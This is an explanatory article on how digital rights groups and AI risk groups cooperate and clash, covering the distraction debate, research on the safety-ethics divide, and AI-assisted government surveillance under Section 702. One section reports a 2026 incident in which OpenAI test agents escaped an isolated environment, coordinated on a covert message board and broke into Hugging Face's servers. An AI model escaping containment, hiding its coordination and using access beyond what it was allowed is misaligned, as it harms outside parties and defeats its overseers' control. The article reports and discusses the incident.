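# Digital rights, privacy and AI risk advocacy: shared campaigns, joint coalitions and points of conflict

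## Who the two groups of organisations are and what they want

Digital rights organisations defend privacy, free expression and due process in the use of technology. AI risk organisations mainly aim to prevent catastrophic harm from advanced artificial intelligence. Both lobby the same legislatures, above all in Washington, Brussels and the larger US states, and since 2023 they have increasingly lobbied on the same bills. They sometimes work together, because both want outsiders to check what AI companies do and both fear governments that use AI to watch their populations. They usually clash over measures that would make a company identify or monitor all its users to stop a few dangerous ones.

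Catastrophic risk here means the risk of mass death or very large damage from an AI system, though each law that uses the idea sets its own threshold. AI risk organisations mostly worry about frontier models, the most capable general AI models of their time. Legislators usually define these by the computing power used to train them or by the developer's revenue. Digital rights organisations work on any technology that affects a person's rights, and much of it is far less advanced than a frontier model, such as a telephone tap or a face-matching program in a police van.

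### Digital rights organisations

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), the best-known American digital rights group, grew out of a raid on a games publisher. In early 1990, while tracing copies of a document taken illegally from a telephone company's computer, US Secret Service agents seized the computers of Steve Jackson, who published games in Austin, Texas. They later returned the computers without filing charges. Jackson then discovered that the government had read and deleted his customers' e-mails, and he could find no civil liberties organisation that understood the technology well enough to help him. In July 1990 Mitch Kapor, a software executive; John Perry Barlow, a rancher and Grateful Dead lyricist; and John Gilmore, an early employee of Sun Microsystems, founded EFF to provide that kind of help. According to EFF, the Steve Jackson Games case produced the first ruling that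 e-mail deserves at least as much protection as a telephone call.

EFF's second big case concerned encryption. The government had placed encryption software on the United States Munitions List and therefore barred Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in mathematics, from publishing his program online. EFF's lawyers argued that software code is speech under the First Amendment, and won. Campaigners still use that argument when legislators propose limits on open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run.

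Concerns about encryption and wiretapping also led to the founding of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) in Washington. EPIC's launch notice, *New Privacy Center Established* (1994), put the Clipper chip first among the threats to privacy. The chip was a government design for encryption hardware to which officials would hold a spare key. EPIC's founders also opposed the Digital Telephony proposal, a plan to make telephone companies keep their networks open to wiretaps.

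These fights shaped how the American groups argue. Their lawyers start from a constitutional text, usually the First Amendment on speech or the Fourth on searches and seizures, and ask a judge to apply it to a new technology. European groups rely on the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, the European Convention on Human Rights and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. In international bodies, the same groups cite human rights treaties. When the United Nations began to set up a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, 25 organisations asked for an agenda based on international human rights law (Global Partners Digital, *GDRC Statement Joint Submission to the AI Global Dialogue*, 2026).

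Filing their own lawsuits is only a small part of these groups' legal work. In 2021 EFF filed four new lawsuits and 54 amicus briefs, which are written arguments from someone who is not a party to the case. Groups also file complaints with regulators, demand government records under freedom of information laws, and circulate public sign-on letters, which one or a few groups draft and many sign. They write model laws for legislators to introduce. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a general civil liberties group founded in 1920, has one that requires police to get city council approval before acquiring surveillance equipment.

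EFF has more than 30,000 members who gave money in the past year, and it employs engineers who write privacy software as well as lawyers and lobbyists. The practices it fights include age verification, which uses a document, face scan or other signal to check that a user is above a given age. It also fights the data broker loophole, which is the US government's practice of buying personal data that it would otherwise need a court order to obtain.

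EPIC treats privacy as a fundamental right and has put much of its effort into strengthening the authority of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection regulator, over companies that misuse data. According to its *About Us* page, EPIC also runs an AI programme through which it calls for transparency and oversight wherever businesses or agencies use software to make decisions about people.

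European Digital Rights (EDRi) is a network of more than 50 non-governmental organisations, according to EDRi's *Our Network*. Its members consider the GDPR a good start but think governments enforce it too weakly. The European AI & Society Fund's *Interview with Sarah Chander and Ella Jakubowska from EDRi* introduces two staff members who worked on the EU's AI Act and on the use of biometric data.

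Access Now, an EDRi member with staff on five continents, began in 2009 as an emergency team that helped Iranians get back online when their government blocked the internet around a disputed election. It still runs a 24-hour security helpline for activists and journalists, and leads a campaign against internet shutdowns with more than 345 organisations from 106 countries.

On AI, these groups mostly focus on who is using a system on whom, and whether the people it is used on can refuse or appeal. Some want certain systems banned entirely. In July 2025 a coalition of more than 90 organisations, including EPIC and the campaign group Fight for the Future, launched a "People's AI Action Plan" to oppose the White House's own plan. In their announcement, which the AI Now Institute published, they call for teachers, workers, healthcare providers, parents and the communities most affected to have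 a say, including in deciding "that some AI technologies are never used at all".

### AI risk organisations

AI risk organisations have two main fears. The first is misuse, in which someone uses a capable model to cause large-scale harm, for instance by making a biological weapon or attacking a power grid. The second is loss of control, in which a system more capable than its makers pursues aims they did not intend and can no longer correct. The Future of Life Institute's *Our Position on AI* (2024) adds extreme concentration of power, which includes governments using AI for "Orwellian surveillance and control". A leading AI risk organisation's official position therefore includes a classic digital rights concern, though for its own reasons.

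Few of these groups did policy work before 2023. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) dates from 2014 and spent its early years on conferences, research grants and principles for researchers. In March 2023 it published an open letter that asked AI companies to pause their largest experiments for six months, and more than 30,000 people signed. PauseAI formed in May and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund in July. The newcomers were small. The Action Fund had two employees and revenue of $718,870 that year, according to Cause IQ, which compiles the tax filings of US charities. Their arrival also set off a dispute over priorities. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), for example, objected that people who had long warned of AI's harms to society had received much less attention.

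FLI remains the most varied of these groups. It makes grants and lobbies for licences, audits and legal liability for AI developers, and for a moratorium of at least 15 years on superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses human abilities in general. In Brussels it pressed for the AI Act to cover general-purpose AI models, the Act's term for models that can perform a wide range of tasks, and it says it succeeded.

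The Center for AI Safety Action Fund frames its arguments in terms of national security and wants the United States to keep its lead in AI, so its position differs from that of advocates of a pause. The proposals in its *Action Fund Policy Priorities* include a registry of advanced AI chips, hardware that disables a chip in an unauthorised country, protection for whistleblowers, and know-your-customer checks, which would require AI providers to verify and record who their customers are.

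ControlAI lobbies legislators directly in Britain and the United States, and has written draft bills for both. ControlAI's *2025 Impact report* claims that the group briefed over 200 parliamentarians in little more than a year and built a coalition of more than 110 British lawmakers who call superintelligence a national security threat. These are the group's own figures, and being briefed does not commit a lawmaker to vote for its proposals. ControlAI also pays popular video makers. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that a single paid collaboration drew 1.6 million views, while everything on the group's own YouTube channel in 2025 and 2026 drew just over 8,000.

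PauseAI is a street protest movement. Joep Meindertsma founded it in Utrecht after putting his job on hold, and its first action, according to PauseAI's *About Us*, was a protest outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels. It has since organised protests in thirteen countries ahead of one summit, but the crowds are small. The largest AI safety protest PauseAI could cite, in London, drew 300 people.

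The Future Society, a nonprofit active in Brussels, offers technical advice. A typical example is a May 2026 memo from its *Research and Insights* on what the AI Act's requirement for "state of the art" safety should mean for developers of the most advanced models.

### Organisations in between

Five groups that turn up often in the disputes over AI law resist this sorting.

Brad Carson, a former congressman, and the entrepreneur Eric Gastfriend founded Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) in late 2023. ARI's *AI Policy Advocacy in the Public Interest* divides its work into consumer protection (including tools that threaten privacy), national security, and the misuse and misalignment of powerful systems. This work covers concerns from both the digital rights and AI risk fields, and ARI's donors also come from both. Its method leans towards risk, and "regulating according to risk" is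 one of the ten principles in its *Steering AI Policy in the Right Direction*. ARI can differ sharply from EFF on speech. EFF has for decades defended Section 230, the law that shields online platforms from liability for what their users post, but Carson told a Senate committee in March 2026 that Congress should not repeat that law's mistakes with AI, and he described the criticism of it as right (*Testimony of Brad R. Carson*, 2026).

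Encode began with a digital rights campaign and moved towards AI risk. Sneha Revanur founded it in 2020, aged 15, according to KQED's *Meet the 19-Year-Old From Silicon Valley Leading the Youth-Led Charge on AI*. Her first campaign opposed a California ballot measure that would have replaced cash bail with algorithmic risk scores. By October 2023 the group was co-writing a letter with FLI on "both present harms and emerging threats". It later campaigned for two state laws on frontier models, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, and against preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. In that dispute, a federal "floor" lets states demand more than federal law does, and a "ceiling" forbids it. Zershaaneh Qureshi describes Encode's present allies as family-first conservatives, bereaved mothers, Hollywood actors and AI safety researchers. Encode also counts the TAKE IT DOWN Act,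 which makes deepfake pornography a federal crime, among its successes. EFF opposed that law because its removal rules could lead to lawful speech being taken down.

The Center for AI and Digital Policy has roots in privacy advocacy through its founder, Marc Rotenberg, who was previously executive director of EPIC. In March 2023 it asked the FTC to halt further commercial releases of OpenAI's GPT-4. Filing an FTC complaint is a standard method for privacy lawyers, but the demand was closer to FLI's. The Center for Humane Technology began with the harm social media do to attention and mental health. Its founders now make a similar argument about AI, that competition pushes companies to release products before they are safe, and they apply it to both chatbots for teenagers and catastrophic risk.

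Demand Progress is a progressive campaign group with interests well beyond technology, but surveillance is one of its oldest causes. It lobbies for limits on Section 702 of the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which allows warrantless collection of foreigners' communications abroad and also captures Americans' messages. Its sister organisation, the Demand Progress Education Fund, joined the People's AI Action Plan.

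### Rights claims and risk claims

The two kinds of organisation differ more in how they argue than in the subjects they cover. Digital rights and privacy groups argue from rights, which limit what anyone may do to a person, whatever the benefit to others. They therefore rule out some options before weighing harms and benefits. AI risk groups weigh every option, comparing the probability and size of its harms with what society would gain.

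Live face recognition by police shows the difference. A camera films a street, software turns every face into a string of numbers and compares it with a watchlist, and an officer receives an alert when the similarity passes a set threshold. In an invented example, 50,000 people walk past in a day and ten of them are on the list. The software spots eight of the ten and raises false alerts for about ten of the others, or one in every 5,000. If officers act on every alert, they stop about eighteen people, about ten of them by mistake.

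Someone who argues from risk asks whether finding eight wanted people is worth ten mistaken stops, plus effects that are harder to count, such as people staying away from a demonstration. If false alerts fell tenfold, only one mistaken stop would remain, which may well tip the balance in favour of the cameras. Someone who argues from rights objects that the police measured the faces of the other 49,990 people, whom nobody suspected of anything. More accurate software doesn't reduce that number, and if anything it makes the problem worse, because the police can then track people reliably.

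This contrast is slightly oversimplified, because most rights in human rights law are not absolute. A state may interfere with privacy if the law provides for it and the interference is necessary and proportionate to a legitimate aim, so rights-based reasoning also involves some weighing. In a letter about spyware in Serbia, quoted in the MacArthur Foundation's *Defending Online Rights and Freedoms*, EDRi itself objected that such tools "disproportionately" interfere with fundamental rights. But some conditions must be met however large the benefit. In 2020 the Court of Appeal in London accepted that South Wales Police's use of live face recognition had been proportionate but ruled it unlawful, partly because the rules left officers too much discretion over whom to put on the watchlist and where to place the cameras.

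Digital rights groups and AI risk groups can both oppose face recognition cameras but disagree about the scale at which they become objectionable. EPIC objects when a local police force uses face recognition to identify activists. FLI objects to surveillance that leads to extreme concentration of power, which a national camera network might do but one van in one city does not.

Risk claims can lead to prohibitions as strict as those rights claims support. If the possible harm is human extinction, even a small probability outweighs almost any benefit, and Future of Life Institute has collected more than 134,000 signatures for a ban on developing superintelligence. That ban would lift if there were broad scientific consensus that the work could proceed safely and strong public support for it, whereas a campaigner who thinks that police should never scan a crowd would still object however well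 the technology was engineered.

Each side's way of arguing has a weakness that the other tends to attack. Arguments about AI risk depend on the probability of losing control of a system that does not exist yet. Nobody can measure that probability the way police can measure a false alert rate, so the calculation rests on judgement. A rights claim needs someone whose rights an identifiable actor has infringed. The student who could not publish his program had a case to bring, but if a model might one day help someone build a weapon, there will usually be no plaintiff until the harm is done. This partly explains why digital rights organisations employ so many litigators and AI risk organisations spend most of their effort on legislators.

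## Whether warnings of catastrophe draw attention from present harms

Many digital rights campaigners think AI risk organisations take up too much of legislators' time, a complaint known as the distraction argument. They argue that the public can worry about only so many things and a legislature can pass only so many laws, and that dramatic warnings that AI might wipe out humanity take up a large share of public concern and legislative time. In their view, AI companies benefit because investors are drawn to a product that sounds powerful enough to end the world, and because rules for future systems do not restrict today's products. Meanwhile, people whom AI already harms, such as benefit claimants whom software wrongly flags for fraud, wait longer for help.

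### The letters of 2023

The argument became a public quarrel in March 2023, over an open letter from the Future of Life Institute (FLI) calling for a six-month pause. The letter cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper about the harms of large language models, in support of its case. The paper's authors objected in a reply published on 31 March through the Distributed AI Research Institute, which one of them, Timnit Gebru, had founded.

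In reply, DAIR (2023) complained that FLI had addressed none of the harms already under way, and listed the exploitation of workers, the mass taking of data, the flood of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands. It blamed this omission on longtermism, the view that the interests of the vast number of people who may live in the future should weigh heavily in decisions today. It also argued that describing software as a "powerful digital mind" shifts responsibility from the people who build it to the software itself. It agreed with FLI on some points, including watermarks for synthetic media and the principle that unelected technology executives should not make decisions about AI alone.

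Margaret Mitchell, who also co-wrote the paper, said that ignoring active harms "is a privilege that some of us don't have", according to Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*. She was then chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind joined more than 350 researchers and executives in signing a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war (Goudarzi, 2023, *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*). Critics who claim that companies gain from such warnings have since cited the executives who signed it while selling the technology.

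Many digital rights organisations took up the argument that autumn. The British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, had called an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park for 1 and 2 November. Two days before it opened, more than 100 organisations and individuals wrote to him describing the summit as a missed opportunity. Open Rights Group, a British digital rights organisation, coordinated the letter with the Trades Union Congress and Connected by Data, which campaigns for a public say over data. The signatories included Access Now, Privacy International, ARTICLE 19 and Amnesty International.

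According to *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”* (Cantwell-Corn, 2023), the signatories objected to a closed event about remote risks, at which the companies building frontier systems would help shape the rules for those systems. They wrote about people who lose a job because of an algorithm or are put under biometric surveillance by the police. They also wrote that dealing with present harms would "lay the foundations for managing future risks". Their dispute with the summit's organisers was therefore about what to do first and who should take part.

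Damini Satija, who led Amnesty International's work on algorithms, warned against a summit devoted to speculation about existential threats "at the expense of" people already suffering from AI. The week before, Sunak had praised AI as a way to catch benefit cheats. Satija replied that the Department for Work and Pensions had unfairly targeted disabled people with similar technology, and that the Dutch tax authorities had used a discriminatory system to look for child benefit fraud.

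### What people worry about after reading the headlines

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) is the most direct test of the argument. The two political scientists ran three online experiments between February and June 2024, with 10,800 participants in total, mostly American and some British. One group read five news headlines, with opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another group read about immediate harms such as bias, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten all the items in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone would not affect the results. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely those harms were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

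In Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, people who read headlines about extinction were, on the whole, no less worried afterwards about bias, misinformation and lost jobs. This is evidence against the claim that warnings of catastrophe distract people from present harms. The headlines raised participants' ratings of AI's capacity for existential harm by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Ratings of its capacity for immediate harm also rose in the first experiment, by 0.18 points. In the third, the rise was smaller and was no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of hypotheses tested. In every group of the third experiment, participants thought AI more capable of immediate harms than of existential ones, and thought the immediate harms more likely.

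One result did point the other way. In the second experiment, participants who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, narrowly missing significance after correction. The third and largest experiment found no such drop. The earlier result is therefore weak support for the critics, though it makes the "do not" in the paper's title slightly too strong. In the text, Hoes and Gilardi say more carefully that they found no consistent evidence of distraction.

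The experiments have two limits that matter more. Participants read a handful of headlines once, which may affect people differently than years of coverage would. They also rated each harm separately, so they could worry more about one without worrying less about another. But legislators have limited time, and a committee that spends a month on a bill about frontier models can't spend that month on face recognition, even if its members worry about both.

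The signatories of the Bletchley letter objected to a government's agenda and guest list, which cannot be measured by how concerned voters are. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how people attribute human qualities to chatbots, likewise treats the study as evidence that individuals are not distracted, but leaves open the effects on funding, political agendas and regulators' attention. On the AI risk side, *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* concludes from the study that the charge "simply is not true", but an experiment on survey participants cannot establish that.

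There is also some doubt about how much attention the warnings attract. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that campaigns about extinction have not produced lasting public mobilisation, because people find it hard to dwell on their own deaths or imagine exponential growth, and don't see how the story relates to their lives. Concern rises, they say, when a message is about jobs, relationships or mental health, and they tested messages on 1,063 people to check this. If they are right, warnings of extinction are a poor way to get the public's attention, and AI risk organisations have a self-interested reason to talk about present harms.

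### Legislators' time and companies' gains

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, broke the distraction argument into its premises and found most of them unsupported. Uuk works for FLI and so had a stake in the answer, but readers can check the paper's reasoning.

They point out that lawmakers kept dealing with present harms after 2023. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud, disinformation and lost jobs. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed several bills on problems such as deepfakes, but vetoed SB 1047, the bill on catastrophic risk from the largest models. EFF had opposed SB 1047 partly because it considered the bill a distraction. This is decent evidence that warnings of catastrophe did not take over the agenda. It doesn't show that the warnings drew no attention from present harms, because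 a bill takes up hearings and lobbyists' time whether or not the governor signs it.

The Bletchley summit is the critics' strongest example. Three of its four round tables on risk dealt with misuse of frontier models, unpredictable advances or loss of control, and one covered democracy, human rights and fairness. The organisers said existing national and international processes were a better place to address present harms. Swoboda and colleagues compare this to a climate summit, which concentrates on global warming and leaves local air pollution to others. The comparison is less reassuring to Amnesty because the British government was not regulating welfare algorithms at home, and Satija complained that the prime minister was promoting them. ARTICLE 19 made a similar complaint about the growing use of AI for surveillance in Britain in *UK AI safety must start with protecting human rights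 at home*.

Funding did not obviously move away from work on present harms either. The Ford Foundation gave Gebru's institute $1 million over three years in 2021 and $1.1 million over two years in August 2023. On the day the Bletchley summit opened, ten American philanthropies announced more than $200 million for work on the harms AI already causes. But the distraction argument depends on whether these groups would have received more if no one had talked about extinction, which nobody can observe.

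The claim that companies gain from these warnings is harder to judge. Investment in generative AI grew almost eightfold in 2023, to $25.2 billion, but Swoboda and colleagues think the success of ChatGPT explains both the investment and the alarm. They add that executives in other dangerous industries, such as tobacco, usually play down the risks. They also mention a complaint by OpenAI whistleblowers, who alleged that the company's contracts stopped staff from telling regulators about safety problems. OpenAI would have little reason to impose such restrictions if it profited from talk of danger.

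Critics reasonably reply that vague warnings advertise a product without inviting the lawsuits that specific ones do. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, traces the habit to 2019, when OpenAI at first withheld its GPT-2 model as too dangerous to release. In Hindustan Times' *‘Primarily a PR story’*, he argues that a company that calls its technology dangerous also tells investors that it is powerful. Whether a warning serves companies' interests therefore depends largely on what they would have to do in response. The May 2023 statement included no specific demands of companies, so executives could sign it without giving anything up. To comply with FLI's pause letter, which the critics attacked first, companies would have had to stop their most valuable work for half a year, and it is difficult to see how that would have served their interests.

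### Two research fields that seldom meet

The dispute among campaigners has a parallel in universities, where some researchers work on AI safety (keeping advanced systems under control) and others on AI ethics (bias, fairness and accountability). Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured how often the two groups write together. They collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, then used keyword lists and a language model, in that order, to identify 6,442 on safety or ethics. Of these, 2,874 matched only safety keywords, 2,959 matched only ethics keywords, and 609 (9.5%) matched both.

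Roytburg and Miller then mapped the co-authorship network of the 4,564 authors who had at least two papers in the set. In this network, 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one field. They concluded that contact between the fields depends on a few people, because the most connected 1% of authors lay on 58% of the shortest paths from one field to the other.

The separation is real but a little less stark than these numbers make it look. When Roytburg and Miller randomly shuffled the labels "safety" and "ethics" among the same authors, the top 1% still lay on 52.9% of the routes. Most of that concentration therefore comes from a normal feature of academic networks, which is that a few people have many co-authors. Also, 51% of the authors in the network count as mixed because their papers matched keywords from both lists. A better sign of a divide is that only 16.9% of pairs of one safety author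 and one ethics author were within five links of each other, compared with 21.5% when the labels were shuffled.

None of this shows that one field grew at the other's expense. The two were almost the same size over the whole period. Roytburg and Miller take no position on whether the distraction argument is correct. They treat the argument as one cause of the separation between the fields, along with engineers' complaint that ethics researchers ask for "justice" without saying what to change in a model.

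Roytburg and Miller propose giving researchers reasons to work together. They suggest shared tests that would require a model both to resist attempts to bypass its safeguards and to treat social groups fairly. They also want conferences to run joint tracks that require technical and social scientists to write together, with reviewers from both fields. Finally, they suggest that safety and ethics researchers share methods. Safety researchers' techniques for examining a model's internal workings could help auditors look for discrimination. Ethics researchers know how to involve affected people in design, which could help decide whose values an advanced system should follow. Roytburg and Miller's data describe the gap but can't show that any of these proposals would close it.

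### Catastrophe built up from smaller harms

Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, disputes an assumption shared by the charge and most replies to it, that present harms and catastrophe are separate. Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) contrasts two routes to disaster. On the "decisive" route, a superintelligent system causes a sudden catastrophe. On the "accumulative" route, many smaller disruptions weaken society over the years, until a shock it would once have survived causes a collapse from which it can't recover. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) had already suggested ways in which existing systems could add to existential risks from other sources.

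Kasirzadeh illustrates the slow route with a story set in 2040. Fabricated video has made public debate almost impossible. Criminals use hijacked household devices to attack power and communication networks. Governments watch everyone, so people censor themselves and stop trusting institutions. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack blacks out power grids on three continents. Markets crash, and riots break out among people who no longer believe official information. Governments are too occupied with domestic problems to cooperate, and they gradually end up at war.

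This account appeals to digital rights organisations because it counts mass surveillance and the loss of rights among the causes of catastrophe. Campaigning against them would then also reduce existential risk, so nobody would have to choose between the two goals.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out. She answers that today's world is far more connected, and cites COVID-19 as an example of how quickly a local crisis becomes global. The example only partly supports her argument, since the pandemic spread everywhere but societies recovered. She also addresses the objection that so many interacting causes are impossible to predict, replying that this is a reason to monitor them and build simulations. She shows how accumulated harms could end in catastrophe, but doesn't estimate how likely this is. Someone who thinks such a gradual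 catastrophe is very unlikely would still have to decide how to divide a legislature's time.

### The same companies, different remedies

AI risk campaigners also argue that the same few companies cause both kinds of harm, and can do so because nobody holds them to account. This argument doesn't depend on any forecast. An outside auditor with access to a developer's records could check in one visit for leaked personal data and for help with biological weapons. Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who wrote the Stochastic Parrots paper, came close to this position in 2023, when they called for laws that would make companies disclose their training data and answer for what their products do.

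The weakness of this reply is that many of the harms that digital rights groups fight come from organizations other than the developers of frontier models. A tax authority harmed the Dutch parents, and a government department harmed the disabled claimants. A law that applies only to frontier developers would not have helped either group. They needed notice that software had flagged them, a reason, and an official with the power to correct the mistake.

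Present and catastrophic harms may need different remedies even when they come from the same company. Swoboda and colleagues concede that removing biased and toxic material from training data is an obvious remedy for present harms but might do nothing against existential ones. Kasirzadeh thinks superintelligence would call for central control modelled on nuclear non-proliferation, while accumulated harms would call for a network of regulators who each watch one sector and share their findings. She favours both, but each needs its own law, staff and budget. Some precautions against catastrophe, such as know-your-customer checks, would also add to the harms that digital rights groups fight.

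The reply is therefore strongest for rules that open AI companies to outside scrutiny, and weak for rules on how police forces, employers and welfare offices use AI, where the two sides do compete for time.

### After the summer of 2026

The line between present and speculative harms became harder to draw in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped an environment meant to be isolated and broke into Hugging Face's servers. Researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety nonprofits, later examined some of OpenAI's records. They found that about 1,200 agents had posted more than 70,000 messages on a covert message board and that 700 had taken part in the attack, according to CBS News' *The OpenAI-Hugging Face hack was just the beginning, experts say*. Anthropic and Meta then disclosed smaller incidents of their own.

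In 2023 Gebru and her co-authors described the risks in FLI's letter as hypothetical. That part of their criticism is less convincing now that a company has suffered a break-in that no human ordered, although a break-in is far less serious than extinction. The Nation's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* concluded from the attack that people should be afraid and that governments should regulate aggressively.

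Gebru's other argument, about language and responsibility, has held up much better, and she repeated it immediately. In LinkedIn comments reported in The National's *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?* (2026), she called OpenAI's announcement a masterclass in marketing. In her view, OpenAI had used bots to exploit Hugging Face's security flaws, and Hugging Face had caught it. She had half expected somebody to go to prison, but complained that the press was writing about "rogue" models instead of what the company had done.

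Other sceptics also accepted the facts but criticised how people described them. Marcus (2026), in *Dwarkesh Patels's wildly popular but dangerously misleading account*, endorsed a complaint by the neuroscientist Anil Seth about a viral post that described the agents as a series of "secret AI civilizations". Seth agreed that the agents had done unexpectedly bad things and that companies must test and contain their systems much better. In October the journalist Eoin Higgins went further in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives* (Higgins, 2026), arguing that OpenAI had simply failed to restrict its agents properly and that panicked commentators had repeated the industry's own story about how powerful its products are.

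FLI's response to the incident was surprisingly close to Gebru's, in that both blamed OpenAI. Hamza Chaudhry, who works on AI and national security at FLI, compared the company to a chemical manufacturer whose product had eaten through its container and spilled into the neighbourhood. He told The National that nobody would admire the chemical and that people would demand transparency, accountability and stronger guardrails against worse spills. But Gebru was asking why nobody faced punishment for what looked to her like ordinary computer crime, while Chaudhry also wanted protection against future accidents.

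## Government surveillance with AI

State surveillance seems a natural subject for digital rights and AI risk organisations to work on together, because digital rights groups have fought it since the 1990s and the Future of Life Institute counts it among the ways AI could concentrate power. Two American disputes in 2026 show how much they have cooperated in practice. In one, Congress argued over whether to renew Section 702. In the other, the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic after it refused to let the military use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans. Both disputes involve the same gap in US law. Agencies can obtain a great deal of information about Americans without asking a judge, and few rules limit what a model may do with it afterwards.

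### From phone data to a ranked list

Ruth Alvarez, a hypothetical pharmacist in Toledo, Ohio, has a weather app on her phone that records her location every few minutes and passes it to a data broker, a company that gathers and sells personal data. The broker's file contains a long list of times and coordinates and an advertising identifier, a string of characters that apps use to recognise a phone, but not her name. A federal agency buys the file in a bulk order covering the Midwest.

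The agency then links the file to other records. The phone is at one address in Toledo most nights and at a pharmacy most weekdays. Property records show who owns the house, so the agency can attach Ruth's name to the identifier. Once it has her name, it can add sightings of her car from roadside cameras, her public posts, and a second broker's record of the web pages she visited. Each record reveals little on its own, but together they suggest that she goes to a particular church, saw a cancer specialist in February and parked beside a protest in March.

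Software could do some of this matching long before language models, but it worked best on structured data such as dates and number plates. A language model can also read messages, posts and documents in most languages, and summarise Ruth's politics and friends on one page. An official could ask it to rank everyone in Ohio by how likely they are to organise a protest, and read only the first hundred names. The model will produce a ranking even if the data can't support one. Someone who reads only the summary may never learn that Ruth's son had borrowed the car that day.

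The cost of staff used to limit government surveillance as much as the law did. In 1989 the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, employed about 91,000 full-time staff in a country of some 16 million, or roughly one for every 180 people. Suppose an analyst needs four hours to read and summarise one person's file. A million files would take four million hours, or a year's work for about 2,000 analysts. If an AI model could do each file for fifty cents, the total would be $500,000. The four hours and the fifty cents are both invented, but the gap in cost is so wide that large errors in either would not change the conclusion.

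US privacy law mostly covers how the government obtains data and has far fewer rules about how the government analyzes it. *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance* (Patel, 2026) argues that using language models for this analysis erodes the rules that protect Americans' civil liberties.

### Searching for an American without a warrant

Ruth also exchanges e-mails with Emre, an old university friend who works for a shipping company in Istanbul. The National Security Agency suspects the company of evading sanctions and makes Emre a target under Section 702. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court approves general procedures for choosing foreign targets, but no judge considers Emre's case individually. American technology companies must hand over the targets' communications, so Ruth's e-mails to Emre go into the government's database.

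Months later, an FBI agent wonders whether Ruth knew about the shipments. To get her e-mails from her provider, the agent would have to convince a judge that there was probable cause, or solid grounds to suspect her. But the agent needs only approval from within the FBI to search the Section 702 database for her address and find the e-mails already there. Campaigners call this a backdoor search.

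Courts disagree about whether the Constitution allows the government to search the database for Americans without a warrant. In 2019, in *United States v. Hasbajrami*, a federal appeals court in New York held that searching the database is a separate Fourth Amendment event from collecting the messages. It sent the case back to a lower court, which concluded in a decision published in 2025 that a search for an American requires a warrant. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Security Without a Blank Check* (2026) explains that the judge relied on a Supreme Court ruling that police need a warrant to search a mobile phone even after lawfully seizing it. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court has taken a different view, so reformers want Congress to settle the matter.

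Through the data broker loophole, agencies can get Ruth's location history without using Section 702. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court ruled that police generally need a warrant to make a phone company hand over a week or more of a customer's location records. Government lawyers have interpreted the ruling as applying only when the government compels a company to hand over data, not when an agency buys similar data from a willing seller. On that reading, an agency without the warrant it would need to demand Ruth's records from her phone company can buy her location history from a broker, along with that of everyone else in Toledo.

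### The campaign over Section 702

In March 2026, a month before Section 702 was due to expire, Demand Progress and the Project On Government Oversight brought together 133 organisations to write to the leaders of both parties in Congress. The White House wanted a "clean" renewal, with no new privacy rules. The signatories asked Congress to close the data broker loophole before renewing the law, by requiring agencies to get a judge's approval before they buy personal data. They argued that this would protect people before agencies fed the purchased data into AI surveillance systems, according to Common Dreams' *Rights and Tech Coalition Calls On Congress to End Warrantless Mass Surveillance*. They also cited a poll in which 80% of Americans wanted a warrant requirement for such purchases.

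Few of the reformers in Congress wanted to abolish Section 702. Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Mike Lee, a Republican, had introduced a bill in February that would renew it and effectively close the data broker loophole. Durbin called the programme a valuable tool, but objected that the government was using it for thousands of warrantless searches of Americans' private communications.

Lawmakers could not agree on renewal terms, so Section 702 lapsed on 12 June for the first time since Congress passed it in 2008. Collection has continued, and can continue until March 2027, under the surveillance court's existing approvals. The lapse removed the immediate deadline, which had been the strongest argument for a quick renewal without changes.

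ARI, which works on both consumer protection and AI risk, used the pause to argue for a warrant rule. In August its policy analyst Allie Maloney backed the bipartisan Government Surveillance Reform Act. The bill would generally require an agent to get a warrant before looking for Ruth's messages in the database, but the agent could search first if there were an immediate threat to someone's life. Maloney argued that this would not hinder the agencies much, since an agent with good reason to think an American was involved in a threat could likely show probable cause.

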